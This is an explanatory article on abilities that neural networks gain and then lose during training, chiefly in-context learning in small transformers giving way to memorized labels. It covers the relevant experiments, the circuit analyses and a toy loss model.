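# Abilities that appear and then fade during neural network training

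## What it means for an ability to fade during training

A neural network can gain an ability partway through training and lose it before training ends, even though the quantity being optimized keeps improving. Researchers call an ability transient if it rises clearly above its starting level and later falls substantially in the same training run. In the best-studied case, small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, first learn to solve a task from examples in their input and then increasingly give answers memorized in training. Similarly, diffusion models, which generate images, first produce novel pictures and later reproduce pictures from their training set.

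### Steps, loss and checkpoints

A neural network turns an input into an output through many arithmetic operations that use a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training usually starts from random weights. At each step, the network processes a small batch of examples, and a formula measures the error in its outputs, called the training loss. An optimization procedure then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the loss on that batch.

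A language model trains on stretches of text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, uses the line "I like my coffee with cream and", which most readers would finish with "sugar". The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token is "sugar", the loss is about 0.7 when the model gave it a probability of 0.5 and about 3.0 when the probability was 0.05. Each point on a loss curve averages this loss over thousands of contexts, so it mixes grammar, spelling, facts and everything else the model is learning.

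Averaging the loss over all examples can hide changes in particular abilities. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which smooth overall loss curves hid abrupt breakthroughs in separate skills, which became visible only when researchers split the loss by type of example. The paper also notes that developers can forecast a model's final loss with reasonable accuracy from its size and computing budget, but that methods for forecasting particular abilities are much newer and less consistent.

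A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network's weights at one point in training. Researchers can load any checkpoint and test it as if it were a finished model, so testing a series of checkpoints from one run shows what the network could do at each point.

The tests usually differ from the training objective. The loss measures how well the network does on data like its training data, while users want to know whether a model can solve a problem it has never met or follow an unfamiliar pattern. Inputs drawn from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, and inputs from a different source are out-of-distribution. The loss contains no term for out-of-distribution inputs, so the network can get worse on them while the loss falls. It can also get worse on a kind of input that does occur in training with little effect on the average loss. If that kind makes up 1 per cent of the data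 and its loss rises by 0.5, the average rises by only 0.005, which an improvement of 0.01 on the remaining 99 per cent more than offsets.

### Layers, attention heads and circuits

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the numbers. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position separately.

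*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes a 2019 analysis of the language model BERT in which individual attention heads specialized in linking verbs to their direct objects or nouns to their determiners, with over 75 per cent accuracy. Trott and a collaborator looked for heads that help determine the meaning of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In a small model, some heads began attending to the adjective at the same point in training that the model began to tell the senses apart. This timing alone is weak evidence that the heads contributed, so they also disabled those heads, a procedure known as ablation. Performance dropped more than when they disabled random heads, but it did not vanish, and larger models had more redundancy.

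A circuit is a group of connected components that carry out one computation. The most important circuit in what follows centres on the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later reads "Ada", an induction head raises the probability of "Lovelace". It depends on a head in an earlier layer that tags each token with the token before it. The induction head then attends to tokens whose tag matches the current token.

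### Learning from the context and learning in the weights

In-context learning (ICL) means solving a task from examples or information in the input, with no change to the weights. In-weights learning (IWL) means solving it from associations that the weights stored during training. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with the word "green". The word is mostly an adjective in a language model's training data, and the weights store that association. In the sentence "The child sat on the main green", it can be identified as a noun only from the surrounding words.

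In-context learning does not change a model's weights. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the next call therefore starts without anything the model learned from the previous prompt, unless the user supplies it again. This is normal and is separate from fading, in which the model's ability to learn from prompts declines over the course of training.

A network can store associations in its weights only if they repeat often enough. In one experiment in *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), each of roughly 410 million training contexts had its own labeling rule. These were far too many to memorize, so the network had to rely on the context. When the same associations recur, a network can get the right answer from either its weights or the context, and it can switch from one to the other.

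A network trained on a family of tasks can learn a memorizing solution, which fits the specific tasks or examples in the training set, or a generalizing solution, which also works on other tasks from the same source. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, define both precisely for a simple regression problem. The memorizing solution minimizes error on the training tasks, and the generalizing solution minimizes error over all the tasks that could have come up.

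A small example with invented numbers shows the difference. Each task multiplies a number by a fixed slope, and the training set has just two tasks, with slopes 2 and 5. The input contains two examples, 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, and the model must predict the value at 4. The generalizing solution works out a slope of 3 from the examples and correctly answers 12. The memorizing solution averages the two stored slopes, weighting each by how well it fits the examples. If the examples have random noise with a variance of 1, slope 2 gets more than 99.9 per cent of the weight, and the answer is about 8.

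When the examples come from a training task with a true slope of 2, noise might make them 1 → 2.4 and 2 → 4.3. A fresh fit to these points gives a slope of 2.2 and an answer of 8.8. The memorizing solution recognizes the task's slope as 2 and gives the correct answer, 8, so it has a lower loss on the training data. Turnbull and Simon call generalization in this setting "rather paradoxical" because a network gets the best possible training loss by treating every new task as one of the old ones.

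The next table, also invented, follows such a network through five checkpoints. Both tests offer two possible answers, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

| Training step | Training loss | Score on training tasks | Score on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.30 | 50% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1.10 | 74% | 71% |
| 50,000 | 0.60 | 95% | 93% |
| 200,000 | 0.35 | 98% | 78% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.20 | 99% | 54% |

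The loss falls steadily from checkpoint to checkpoint, and the score on training tasks rises throughout. The score on new tasks peaks at step 50,000 and ends near chance level. Anyone who kept only the last checkpoint would conclude that the network had never learned to handle new tasks. Turnbull and Simon obtained curves of this shape from simple statistical learners on the regression problem. As the amount of training data grew, error on the training tasks fell steadily, while error on new tasks fell and then rose.

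Fading is not always a defect. Turnbull and Simon note that a model should ideally rely on its memorized facts when its prompt contains false information.

### Three things that look similar

The fading of an ability most resembles ordinary overfitting. A network overfits when it fits the particular examples in its training set, including their accidental features, so that its loss on fresh examples from the same source rises while its training loss falls. Testing on a held-out sample of the training data catches this, but it may not catch the loss of a transient ability. In Turnbull and Simon's curves, the error on training tasks is measured on fresh sequences, and it still improves to the end. The network in the 2023 experiment on in-context learning saw at most 640 million of about 1.87 × 10²⁷ possible training sequences, so it cannot have been reproducing memorized sequences, but the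 associations inside them did repeat. One could reasonably call this overfitting at the level of tasks, whereas the usual check tests for overfitting at the level of examples.

Catastrophic forgetting follows a change in the training data. A network that learns task A and then trains only on task B typically gets worse at A, because the updates for B overwrite the weights that A needed and no further training on A restores them. A transient ability, by contrast, fades while the training data still comes from the same source. The distinction is less clear in large language models, because a training run often passes through its text only once. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that models progressively forget earlier text unless they train on it again, which is a small-scale forgetting effect within a single run.

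Measurement noise can make a constant ability appear to rise and fall. On a test with a few hundred questions, scores vary by several points between checkpoints from noise alone, so the scores after the highest one will look like a decline. A drop is much harder to attribute to chance if it is larger than this variation, continues over successive checkpoints, and recurs when researchers repeat the run from different random starting weights. Repeated runs matter because, as Biderman and colleagues report, even high-level findings can change with the random seed.

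### Behaviour, mechanism and stored information

"The model lost the ability" can describe three different events. The behaviour may disappear, so that the model fails a test it used to pass. Another mechanism may replace the one that produced the behaviour, whether or not test scores change. Or the network may no longer contain the information that the mechanism relied on.

The mechanism behind a behaviour can change while the behaviour stays the same. Biderman and colleagues cite a finding that language models rely less on induction heads for a task as they memorize it in their weights, though they still perform the task. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider pattern in which several internal structures form during training and different ones determine the output at different times. A network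 can also move away from memorization, as in grokking, where it first memorizes its training examples and much later switches to a rule that generalizes.

A test can tell such routes apart only if they lead to different answers. Anand and colleagues ran such a test on MultiBERT, a set of BERT-style language models trained from different random seeds. At each saved checkpoint, they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off a network's internal activations, to tell nouns from adjectives. In "The dog is happy", a word's position and its usual role point to the same answer, but in "The happy is dog" they conflict. As training went on, the probe's answers shifted from matching the word's position to matching its usual role, a change that ordinary sentences would have hidden.

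The same researchers also put random embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words) into the two slots, so position was the only clue. Accuracy spiked early in training and fell to chance by the end. They saw a similar rise and fall in Pythia-1.4B, a language model that predicts text from left to right.

Probe results don't settle what the network still contains. If a probe fails to find the information in one layer, another layer may still hold it in a different form. Finding the information doesn't prove that the network uses it, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from its presence alone. Structures can also remain after they stop being useful. Early interpretability work took great interest in neurons that respond to a single class of input, but Biderman and colleagues recount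 that later studies found these neurons hurt performance and were left over from early training. Researchers can get better evidence of stored information by trying to bring the ability back, either by restoring a component or by retraining briefly and comparing the time needed with the time the ability first took to appear.

### The persistence assumption

For years, most work on in-context learning assumed that once a model had trained long enough for the ability to appear, it would keep the ability as long as the training loss continued to fall. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) called this assumption "persistence". The assumption matters in practice because developers who want small models that are cheap to run often train them on far more data than makes the most efficient use of computing power, and they count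 on the extra training to do no harm.

Singh and colleagues showed that a network does not always keep an ability it has learned. In their small transformers, in-context learning appeared and then gave way to memorized labels while the loss kept falling. The decline was gradual, and they warned that developers might not notice it. They used synthetic data and said they had not tested large language models. They suggested that the many rare words in natural language might delay the effect, which would explain why nobody had reported it in those models.

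Later work found the same pattern in MultiBERT and Pythia models, which were trained on ordinary text, though for a narrow kind of in-context learning. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) reports that real language models lost in-context learning after researchers made them memorize more information in their weights, but ordinary training may never push models this way.

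Abilities other than in-context learning can also fade. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on facts about two groups of entities with matching relations and tested whether it could name an entity's counterpart in the other group, for pairs missing from the training data. In some settings, such as with 1,000 kinds of relation, the network learned to do this and later lost the ability. Its ability to chain two known facts into a new one improved smoothly across the same settings, so one ability can fade while another persists in the same kind of network.

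## In-context learning that gives way to memorized labels

The experiment that disproved the persistence assumption repeated an earlier one but ran up to a hundred times longer. In the earlier experiment, reported in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked why language models can learn from examples in a prompt without being trained to. Researchers had previously produced this ability on purpose by reshuffling the labels in every training sequence, so that a network could find the answer only in the examples in that sequence. Text has no such reshuffling, and a word's meaning stays mostly the same from one document to the next.

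Chan and colleagues suspected that in-context learning arises from the statistics of text. Words are bursty, meaning that a rare name that appears once in an article is likely to appear there again. Most words are also rare. They built sequences of labeled images with these properties and varied each property separately. A transformer learned in context only when the data was both bursty and spread across many rare classes. Raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 strengthened in-context learning and weakened recall of labels stored in the weights. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, never rose above chance on the in-context test, even with a similar number of parameters and a search over training settings.

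These runs lasted 500,000 steps. In some of them in-context learning rose and then declined, which Chan and colleagues mentioned only briefly. The obvious explanation was that part of the training data in those runs was not bursty. In the non-bursty sequences, the context usually held no example of the character to be labeled, so the network had to memorize labels to reduce its loss. When every sequence was bursty, in-context learning showed no sign of fading by the end of the run.

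Singh and colleagues, including Chan and two others from the 2022 project, continued training in that most favourable setting for up to 50 million steps.

### The training task and the two tests

The images come from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Singh and colleagues used 1,600 of the characters as classes and gave each a numeric label that stayed the same throughout training. A training sequence consists of eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image called the query. The network has to predict the query's label, and the loss depends only on that prediction. The default network was a 12-layer transformer with an embedding width of 64, so it represented each item as a list of 64 numbers. A small image-processing network, trained alongside the transformer, converted the drawings into these lists.

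Three of the eight context images show the same character as the query, and three show a second character, so the network cannot succeed by copying the most common label. The remaining two each show a different character. The next table adapts examples from Singh and colleagues. Each letter stands for a character, and repeated letters stand for different drawings of it.

| Sequence | Context | Query | Answer from the context | Answer from the weights | Correct answer |
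|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Y 24, X 23, A 0, X 23, Y 24, B 1, X 23, Y 24 | X | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| ICL test | Y 1, Y 1, X 0, Y 1, X 0, X 0, X 0, Y 1 | X | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| IWL test | A 0, C 2, F 5, B 1, Y 24, D 3, H 7, G 6 | X | none | 23 | 23 |

A network can solve the training sequence in two ways. It can find the earlier drawings of X and copy the label beside them, as an induction head does, or it can ignore the context and recall that X always has the label 23. Switching from one strategy to the other therefore would not improve training accuracy.

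The ICL test separates them by randomly assigning the labels 0 and 1 to two characters in each new sequence. Only these two labels count in the scoring, so chance is 50 per cent. A network that relies on the stored label 23 has no basis for choosing between 0 and 1, so it will score about 50 per cent. Chan and colleagues ran this test on characters the network had never seen, and it scored only slightly higher on characters from training. The IWL test keeps the training labels but leaves the query's character out of the context. The network must choose among all 1,600 labels, so chance is 1 in 1,600.

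Memorization becomes possible because the same images recur so often. At 32 sequences per step, 50 million steps come to 1.6 billion sequences. (Singh and colleagues give 640 million, apparently an arithmetic slip.) Those sequences draw on only 32,000 images, so each image serves as the query about 500 times in the first 500,000 steps and about 50,000 times in a full run.

### The rise and the decline

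Accuracy on the ICL test was still rising after 500,000 steps. It peaked later in the run and then declined gradually until in-context learning had disappeared, while accuracy on the IWL test rose slowly and the training loss kept falling. Both random seeds gave this result. Singh and colleagues plot the accuracies and compare runs by the height of the peak, the step at which it occurs and the steepness of the decline.

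The loss could keep falling after the network reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training sequences, because it also depends on confidence. When the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the loss on that sequence is about 0.010, and at a probability of 0.999 it is about 0.001. Over a long run, only these small gains in confidence are left to learn, and they can favour a different strategy from the one that first got the answers right.

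Performance on the IWL test rises slowly, even though a network that had simply memorized 1,600 labels should do well on it. One reason is that in training, unlike in the test, the context always included the query's character and its correct label. A network could exploit the label's presence without matching any images. A bursty context has only four distinct labels, so a network that restricts its answer to those narrows 1,600 options to four before using any memorized labels.

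Singh and colleagues tested for this by changing the IWL test so that one of the context labels was the correct answer, but attached to the wrong character. Networks scored higher on this version, and their scores began to rise sooner. The lasting strategy later proved to be a hybrid of this kind. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) calls it context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), in which the network recalls the label from its weights but needs to find that label in the context. After in-context learning gives way to memorized labels, the network therefore still makes some use of the context.

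A second variant tests in-context learning more strictly by swapping the labels of two familiar characters, so that X appears with 24 and Y with 23. A network that uses the context answers 24 for X, while one that relies on memorized labels answers 23. The standard ICL test is less strict because the memorized label is not among the options.

The researchers tried these variants in shorter runs with a frozen, pretrained image-processing network. With 1,600 characters, accuracy on the swapped-label test never reached 50 per cent, so the model mostly followed its stored labels even when its in-context ability was at its peak. With 12,800 characters, accuracy rose above 50 per cent and then fell. The standard ICL test showed no decline over the same period, so a developer relying on it would have noticed the fading later.

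### Changes to the data and the network

These transformers are far smaller than large language models, but making them deeper did not preserve in-context learning. Singh and colleagues found no consistent effect of depth. The decline was about equally steep in shallow and deep networks, and an 18-layer network peaked lower than the 12-layer one.

Changing the data had a larger effect. Increasing the number of classes raised the peak of in-context learning and made its decline gentler. With more classes, each one appears less often, which slows memorization. Singh and colleagues reached 12,800 classes by using rotated and mirrored drawings as extra characters. In-context learning still faded, but it took longer.

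Increasing the number of drawings per character from 10 to 15 to 20 raised the peak but made the decline steeper. Chan and colleagues had found that variety within a class encourages in-context learning, apparently because recognizing many versions of a character makes memorization harder. Singh and colleagues compared two datasets with 256,000 image-label pairs each, one with 12,800 classes of 20 images and the other with 1,600 classes of 160. The first gave a higher peak and a gentler decline. The second also gave a lower peak and a faster decline than 1,600 classes of 20 images, so the benefit of variety has a limit. The total amount of data is a poor guide to how long the ability will last, because the way the data is divided into classes also has a large effect.

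All these datasets used each class equally often, whereas word frequencies in natural language roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the frequency of the class with rank x is proportional to x^(−α). A larger exponent α means a more uneven distribution. In an example with 1,600 classes, every class makes up about 0.06 per cent of the data at α = 0. At α = 1, the most common class makes up about 13 per cent and the rarest about 0.008 per cent. At α = 2, the most common class makes up about 61 per cent.

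Chan and colleagues reported that an exponent of 1, close to that of natural language, let one network memorize the common classes and use the context for the others. They measured this between steps 400,000 and 500,000. In the longer runs of Singh and colleagues, the same exponent considerably delayed the peak of in-context learning, and a slow decline followed. The combination of abilities that Chan and colleagues observed may therefore have been temporary. Singh and colleagues infer that in-context learning would disappear completely with more training, though it had not done so in their runs. With an exponent of 2, in-context learning never appeared, because a few very common classes dominated the data and the network could memorize them.

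To move closer to language, Singh and colleagues replaced the images with token embeddings from LLaMA, a family of language models released by Meta. They grouped similar tokens into 3,200 classes of five. One class contained "Britain", "England", "Madrid", "Spanish" and "Espagne". They made two random groupings for each of the four LLaMA sizes, which gave eight datasets. In-context learning peaked lower than in the image experiments and faded sooner, and it was transient in all eight datasets. With one random initialization it did not appear at all. It probably faded faster partly because the dataset was smaller, with 16,000 pairs instead of 32,000. The embeddings were also fixed, and fixing image embeddings sped up the fading in other runs.

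### Penalizing large weights

The most effective remedy Singh and colleagues found was L2 regularization, which adds the sum of the squared weights, scaled by a constant, to the loss. They tried it because fading looks like grokking in reverse, and earlier work had linked weight penalties to grokking.

As Singh and colleagues increased the penalty on weight size, the decline in in-context learning became shallower until it vanished, at least in the runs they tried. Accuracy on the IWL test rose and then fell instead. They concluded that the penalty favors the in-context solution because it needs smaller weights overall than the memorized one.

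The remedy works only over a limited range of strengths. Above 0.0001, the penalty interfered with learning in general. In-context learning became transient again, but accuracy on the IWL test never rose above zero, so memorized labels had not replaced it. Even at moderate strengths, the network retained little or no ability to recall labels from its weights, and the training loss levelled off at a higher value. The only way Singh and colleagues knew to get both abilities in the same network was to stop training at the right time.

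A flat curve over 50 million steps is also weaker evidence than it seems. The curves of Chan and colleagues showed no decline at 500,000 steps, but the decline came later. Over a finite run, a penalty that removes the long-run advantage of memorization could look the same as one that only delays it.

A penalty does not always help. In a simplified one-layer model, *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) finds that in-context learning fades only if a penalty acts on the parameter responsible for it. The two results are compatible if the outcome depends on which weights the penalty reduces most.

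Singh and colleagues examined the fading by penalizing one part of the transformer at a time. Penalizing only the attention layers did not stop in-context learning from fading. Penalizing only the MLP layers, or only the image-processing network, made it last longer. Earlier research on language models had found that facts are stored mainly in the MLP layers, so these penalties probably hindered memorization more than they hindered the use of context.

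### Competition and inexact matching

From these results, Singh and colleagues proposed that the two strategies compete for space in the residual stream, the list of numbers for each item that every layer adds to. If that list is short, the circuits for in-context and in-weights learning may interfere with each other. In-context learning should then fade less in a wider network, and larger embeddings did give higher peaks and gentler declines.

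However, a wider network might simply be better at in-context learning. To check, they trained networks on sequences that only one of the strategies could solve. Greater width consistently improved in-weights learning but not in-context learning, which they took as evidence that width helps by reducing interference. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because they did not identify the two circuits inside the networks or show them using the same numbers. The evidence from the selective penalties is also indirect. In-context learning survived longer when memorization was harder, but this would also happen if the network had ample space and memorization simply gave a lower loss.

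Competition does not explain why memorization wins, but Singh and colleagues conjectured that the reason lies in how attention works. An induction head compares the query with every item in the context, and a function called softmax converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. Each weight is proportional to e raised to the power of the item's score, so it is never exactly zero, and some attention always goes to the wrong images.

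Suppose the three matching images each score 3 and the other five score 0. The matching images then receive 3e³ / (3e³ + 5) of the attention, or about 92 per cent, and the remaining 8 per cent goes to images with other labels. If the matching score rises to 5, their share is about 99 per cent. It approaches 100 per cent only as the score grows without limit. Different people also draw the same character differently, which makes a high score harder to reach. A network that has memorized the label does not depend on this comparison, so it might eventually achieve higher confidence and a lower loss.

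Singh and colleagues left this idea for future work, and it is incomplete. A small amount of stray attention need not limit confidence, because later layers can amplify the difference between the leading label and the rest. A memorizing network also approaches a probability of 1 only gradually. The idea therefore works only if the in-context solution improves more slowly than memorization late in training or makes more mistakes on unusual drawings, and Singh and colleagues measured neither in their 2023 experiments. They also left open why in-context learning appears first if memorization eventually replaces it, but suggested that quirks of the optimizer or favourable starting weights might be responsible.

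### Limits and a later replication

The study did not test a language model, since the LLaMA experiments used only the embeddings. Each experiment had only two random seeds, although the failed LLaMA initialization showed that the outcome can depend on the starting weights. Singh and colleagues also kept every context at eight pairs, although a longer context might strengthen in-context learning. In the doctoral thesis *Learning dynamics of emergent in-context learning in transformers*, Singh (2025) concludes more broadly that useful abilities models now have may not persist as they scale up. The 2023 results make that possibility worth checking, but they do not provide an estimate of how likely it is for a large model trained on text.

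The effect also occurs outside Omniglot. Dragutinović, with Saxe and Singh from the 2023 team, reproduced it in an appendix to *Softmax ≥ Linear*. The items in their task are points on a sphere, each labeled according to which of five reference points is nearest. The context contains 30 labeled points, and the network must label one more. Their network had a single layer with one attention head and an MLP.

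They restricted training to a fixed number of rules, then tested the network on new ones. With two rules, the network memorized them almost at once and did poorly on new rules. With 4, 8 or 16 rules, it first learned to label points from the context and then gradually lost that ability. In the 16-rule run, accuracy on the training rules kept improving while accuracy on new rules fell.

This network was simple enough for the researchers to inspect its weights directly. When in-context learning peaked, the weights resembled a solution the researchers had derived mathematically, in which the head gives more attention to context points near the query and adds up their labels. By the end of training, the weights no longer resembled it. With 512 or 2,048 rules, in-context learning lasted throughout training. This is consistent with Singh and colleagues' finding that it declined more gently when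 they increased the number of classes.

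## Circuits that the fading and the lasting strategy share

The 2023 experiments did not establish which circuits compete or why in-context learning appears at all if another strategy eventually replaces it. To study both questions, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues reproduced the effect in a network small enough to analyze in detail. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, they concluded that in-context learning appears early because it shares components with the strategy that later displaces it. "Coopetition" is a game theory term for cooperation between rivals.

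### The small network and its four tests

The network has two layers with eight attention heads each, and no MLPs. It represents each item as a list of 64 numbers. A training sequence has five items: two drawings, each followed by its label, and then the query drawing. The researchers used the 12,800-class version of Omniglot, which includes rotated and mirrored characters. As in the 2023 experiments, one context drawing always shows the query's character and every character keeps the same label, so the network can answer from the context or from memory.

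Four tests distinguish the strategies. In the table, each letter stands for a character. In training, X has the label 23 and Y has the label 24.

| Sequence | Context | Query | ICL answer | CIWL answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | X 23, Y 24 | X | 23 | 23 |
| ICL test | X 0, Y 1 | X | 0 | none |
| CIWL test | Y 23, B 1 | X | none | 23 |
| IWL test | Y 24, B 1 | X | none | none |
| Flip test | X 24, Y 23 | X | 24 | 23 |

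The Flip test works like the swapped-label test of 2023 and shows which strategy dominates when the network has both. A network using in-context learning copies the 24 beside the earlier X. A network using context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) recalls that X goes with 23, finds 23 in the context, now beside Y, and outputs it. The researchers count 24 as correct, so the score is 100 per cent when in-context learning controls the output and 0 when CIWL does.

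They scored most tests by comparing only the two labels in the context, which makes chance 50 per cent. On the IWL test, the network must choose among all 12,800 labels, so chance is about 0.008 per cent.

In-context learning and CIWL coexisted from about 3 million to about 20 million training sequences. Accuracy on the Flip test peaked above 50 per cent early in this period and then fell to 0, while accuracy on the CIWL test rose towards 100 per cent. Changing the starting weights shifted the timing of the curves but not their shape, and changing the order and selection of the data made almost no difference.

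Pure recall never became the main strategy. Even after training 16 times longer, the network scored only 0.08 per cent on the IWL test, which could be noise. The 2023 networks had also done poorly on this test, but the researchers still call the hybrid strategy surprising. Removing every attention head left a weak form of pure recall, which picked the correct label over a wrong one 62 per cent of the time. Removing this recall and keeping the heads lowered the CIWL score by only 2 percentage points, so performance on that test depended almost entirely on the heads.

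The lack of MLPs may have contributed to this outcome, since earlier research linked those layers to stored facts. When the researchers added MLPs and trained on 1,600 classes with five drawings each, pure recall became much stronger. With MLPs and 12,800 classes of five drawings, in-context learning faded and then returned. This made the final strategy hard to identify, so they limited their main analysis to the network without MLPs.

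### How the network recalls a label from the context

In the trained network, every head in the second layer attends from the query drawing to the label paired with that character in training, no matter which drawing that label is now next to. Each head then copies the label to the output. Interpretability researchers call this pattern a skip-trigram, in which a label appears, a drawing appears later, and the network predicts the label again.

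To test the copying step, the researchers switched off all but one second-layer head and set by hand how it divided its attention between the two labels. The network's answer followed the attention almost perfectly. The first-layer heads contribute almost nothing directly to the output. Cutting their direct connection to it reduced accuracy on the CIWL test from 98.7 to 98.5 per cent.

The second layer still depends heavily on the first layer's output. An attention head computes three vectors, or lists of numbers, from its inputs: the query, the key and the value. How well the query at one position matches the key at another determines how much the head attends to that other position, and the value holds the information the head copies from there. (The query vector is not the query drawing, though here the head computes it at that drawing's position.) The researchers removed the first layer's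 contribution to each vector in turn and left the other two intact.

| Where they removed the first layer's contribution | What the second layer lost | CIWL accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Nothing | 98.7% |
| Query vectors | Processing of what the query drawing looks for | 95.4% |
| Values | Processing of the information it copies | 59.3% |
| Keys | Processing of what each context item offers for matching | 57.5% |

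Without the first layer's contribution to keys or values, the strategy's accuracy falls close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. This is odd, because a one-layer network trained on the same data learned CIWL just as well. The two-layer network had built a more complicated version than it needed, and that version depends on the first layer's contribution to keys and values, as the circuit behind in-context learning typically does.

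### The switch happens in the first layer

In the Flip sequence X 24, Y 23, X, the first-layer head of an induction circuit carries information about the drawing of X to the position of 24 and information about Y to the position of 23. The second-layer head then attends to the label position that matches the query X and copies the label there, 24.

During training, the first-layer heads gradually stop attending to the previous item and attend to their own position instead. At the position of 23, such a head now receives only the label 23. The researchers think it converts the label into something like a typical drawing of its character, so that 23 comes to resemble X. The second-layer head still attends to the label position that matches X, which is now the position of 23. The second layer performs the same operation as before but gives the opposite answer, because the first layer has changed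 what it compares. The researchers could not verify the conversion directly, since the heads spread their information in a way that is hard to read. Their evidence is indirect and comes mainly from the stability of the second layer.

Researchers showed that the second-layer circuit is stable once it forms by exchanging weights between checkpoints of the same run. In one experiment, they replaced the second layer of every checkpoint, and the final step that turns the network's numbers into label scores, with the versions from the end of training. After the initial stretch in which the second-layer circuit forms, the patched networks behaved almost exactly like the originals. A second layer from a network that had stopped learning in context still supported in-context learning when combined with a first layer from the peak of that ability.

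In the reverse experiment, the first layer and input embeddings from one checkpoint replaced those in all later checkpoints. The network then behaved roughly as it had at the chosen checkpoint, although the second layer continued to change. These swaps are stronger evidence than the attention patterns alone, because they show that changing the first layer is enough to change the strategy and that later changes to the second layer have little effect on it.

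The result makes it harder to use induction heads as a sign of in-context learning. The second-layer heads from the induction circuit remain in the final network, but they no longer copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the query. Half of the old circuit is therefore still in place, which matters for attempts to recover the ability.

### Why in-context learning appears at all

Training for CIWL could help in-context learning to form if it builds a second layer that both strategies can use. The researchers tested this with data that only in-context learning can solve, reassigning the labels at random in every sequence so that there was nothing to memorize. The network got stuck on a long plateau, even though in-context learning had no competitor. Its loss stayed near 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, which is the loss from guessing between the two labels in the context. In-context learning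 had appeared quickly on the ordinary training data, where memorized associations also help.

They then repeated the run, but copied in the second layer and output step from the end of the ordinary run, when CIWL had already taken over, and froze them. The network now only had to learn a suitable first layer, and in-context learning appeared quickly.

This does not show that CIWL helped, because the ordinary run had gone through a period of in-context learning that could have shaped its second layer. The researchers therefore trained another network on sequences like those in the CIWL test, which contain the correct label but no drawing of the query's character, so in-context learning is useless on them. They froze second layers from different checkpoints of this run and again trained the rest of the network on data that requires in-context learning.

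Second layers taken from checkpoints between about 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences allowed in-context learning to form, while earlier and later ones did not. The early ones had presumably not yet learned enough. The researchers suspect that the late ones had become too specialized, since nothing in that run rewarded keeping them useful for in-context learning. But in the ordinary run, the second layer was still usable at the end.

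The window shows that training for CIWL alone can build a component that in-context learning can use. It does not show how quickly this happens in the ordinary run, where in-context learning was already strong after about 3 million sequences, well before the window opens in the CIWL-only run. The ordinary data rewards both strategies, which probably trains the shared layer faster, but the experiment did not measure that.

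CIWL can also prevent in-context learning if it develops too far first. The researchers continued training checkpoints from the CIWL-only run on the ordinary data, with all weights free to change. In-context learning appeared and later faded in runs that started from early checkpoints, but it never appeared in runs that started from late ones, even though the data now made it possible.

They summarize the conditions for in-context learning to appear temporarily as "useful", "on the way" and "fast". It must lower the loss, need components that training for the final strategy also builds, and form before that strategy has finished forming. The last condition may explain why Chan and colleagues often found no in-context learning with data that had few classes, since CIWL may form too early when there are fewer associations to learn. In the small network, in-context learning rose and fell only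 weakly with 1,600 classes of 20 drawings each, and did not appear with 1,600 classes of five drawings each.

In-context learning does not seem to be a necessary step towards CIWL. When the researchers prevented the first-layer heads from attending to the previous item, which ruled out in-context learning, CIWL still developed on almost the same schedule. CIWL therefore seems to help in-context learning develop, with little help in the other direction.

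The researchers also checked whether the random starting weights happened to contain a nearly complete in-context circuit. They identified the three first-layer heads that supported in-context learning in the main run, and confirmed that removing them from checkpoints near the peak reduced performance on the ICL test to chance. When they trained again from the same starting weights with those heads switched off throughout, in-context learning appeared slightly later and faded a little more slowly. Other heads had taken over the role, so the effect does not depend on those three heads starting with favorable weights.

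### A toy model of the rise and fall

The researchers condensed this account into a loss function with four lists of numbers, or vectors, which start at random values and change by gradient descent:

L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ₁) × ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

The starred vectors are fixed targets. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the next, and ‖ ‖² means adding up the squares of the results. The researchers also rescaled each sum by its size. In the small transformer, a corresponds to the first-layer attention that in-context learning needs, d to the first-layer attention that CIWL needs, and b and c to the second-layer components that both use.

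The loss for in-context learning is ‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖². Because it depends on the product of a, b and c, improving one vector barely lowers the loss while the others are still wrong. This effect reproduces the long plateau at the start of training, when several parts of a circuit must come together before any of them is useful.

Replacing a with d gives the loss of CIWL. The two losses multiply because a training sequence needs only one working strategy, so the product is small if either strategy succeeds. Both losses contain b and c, so progress on one strategy also helps the other.

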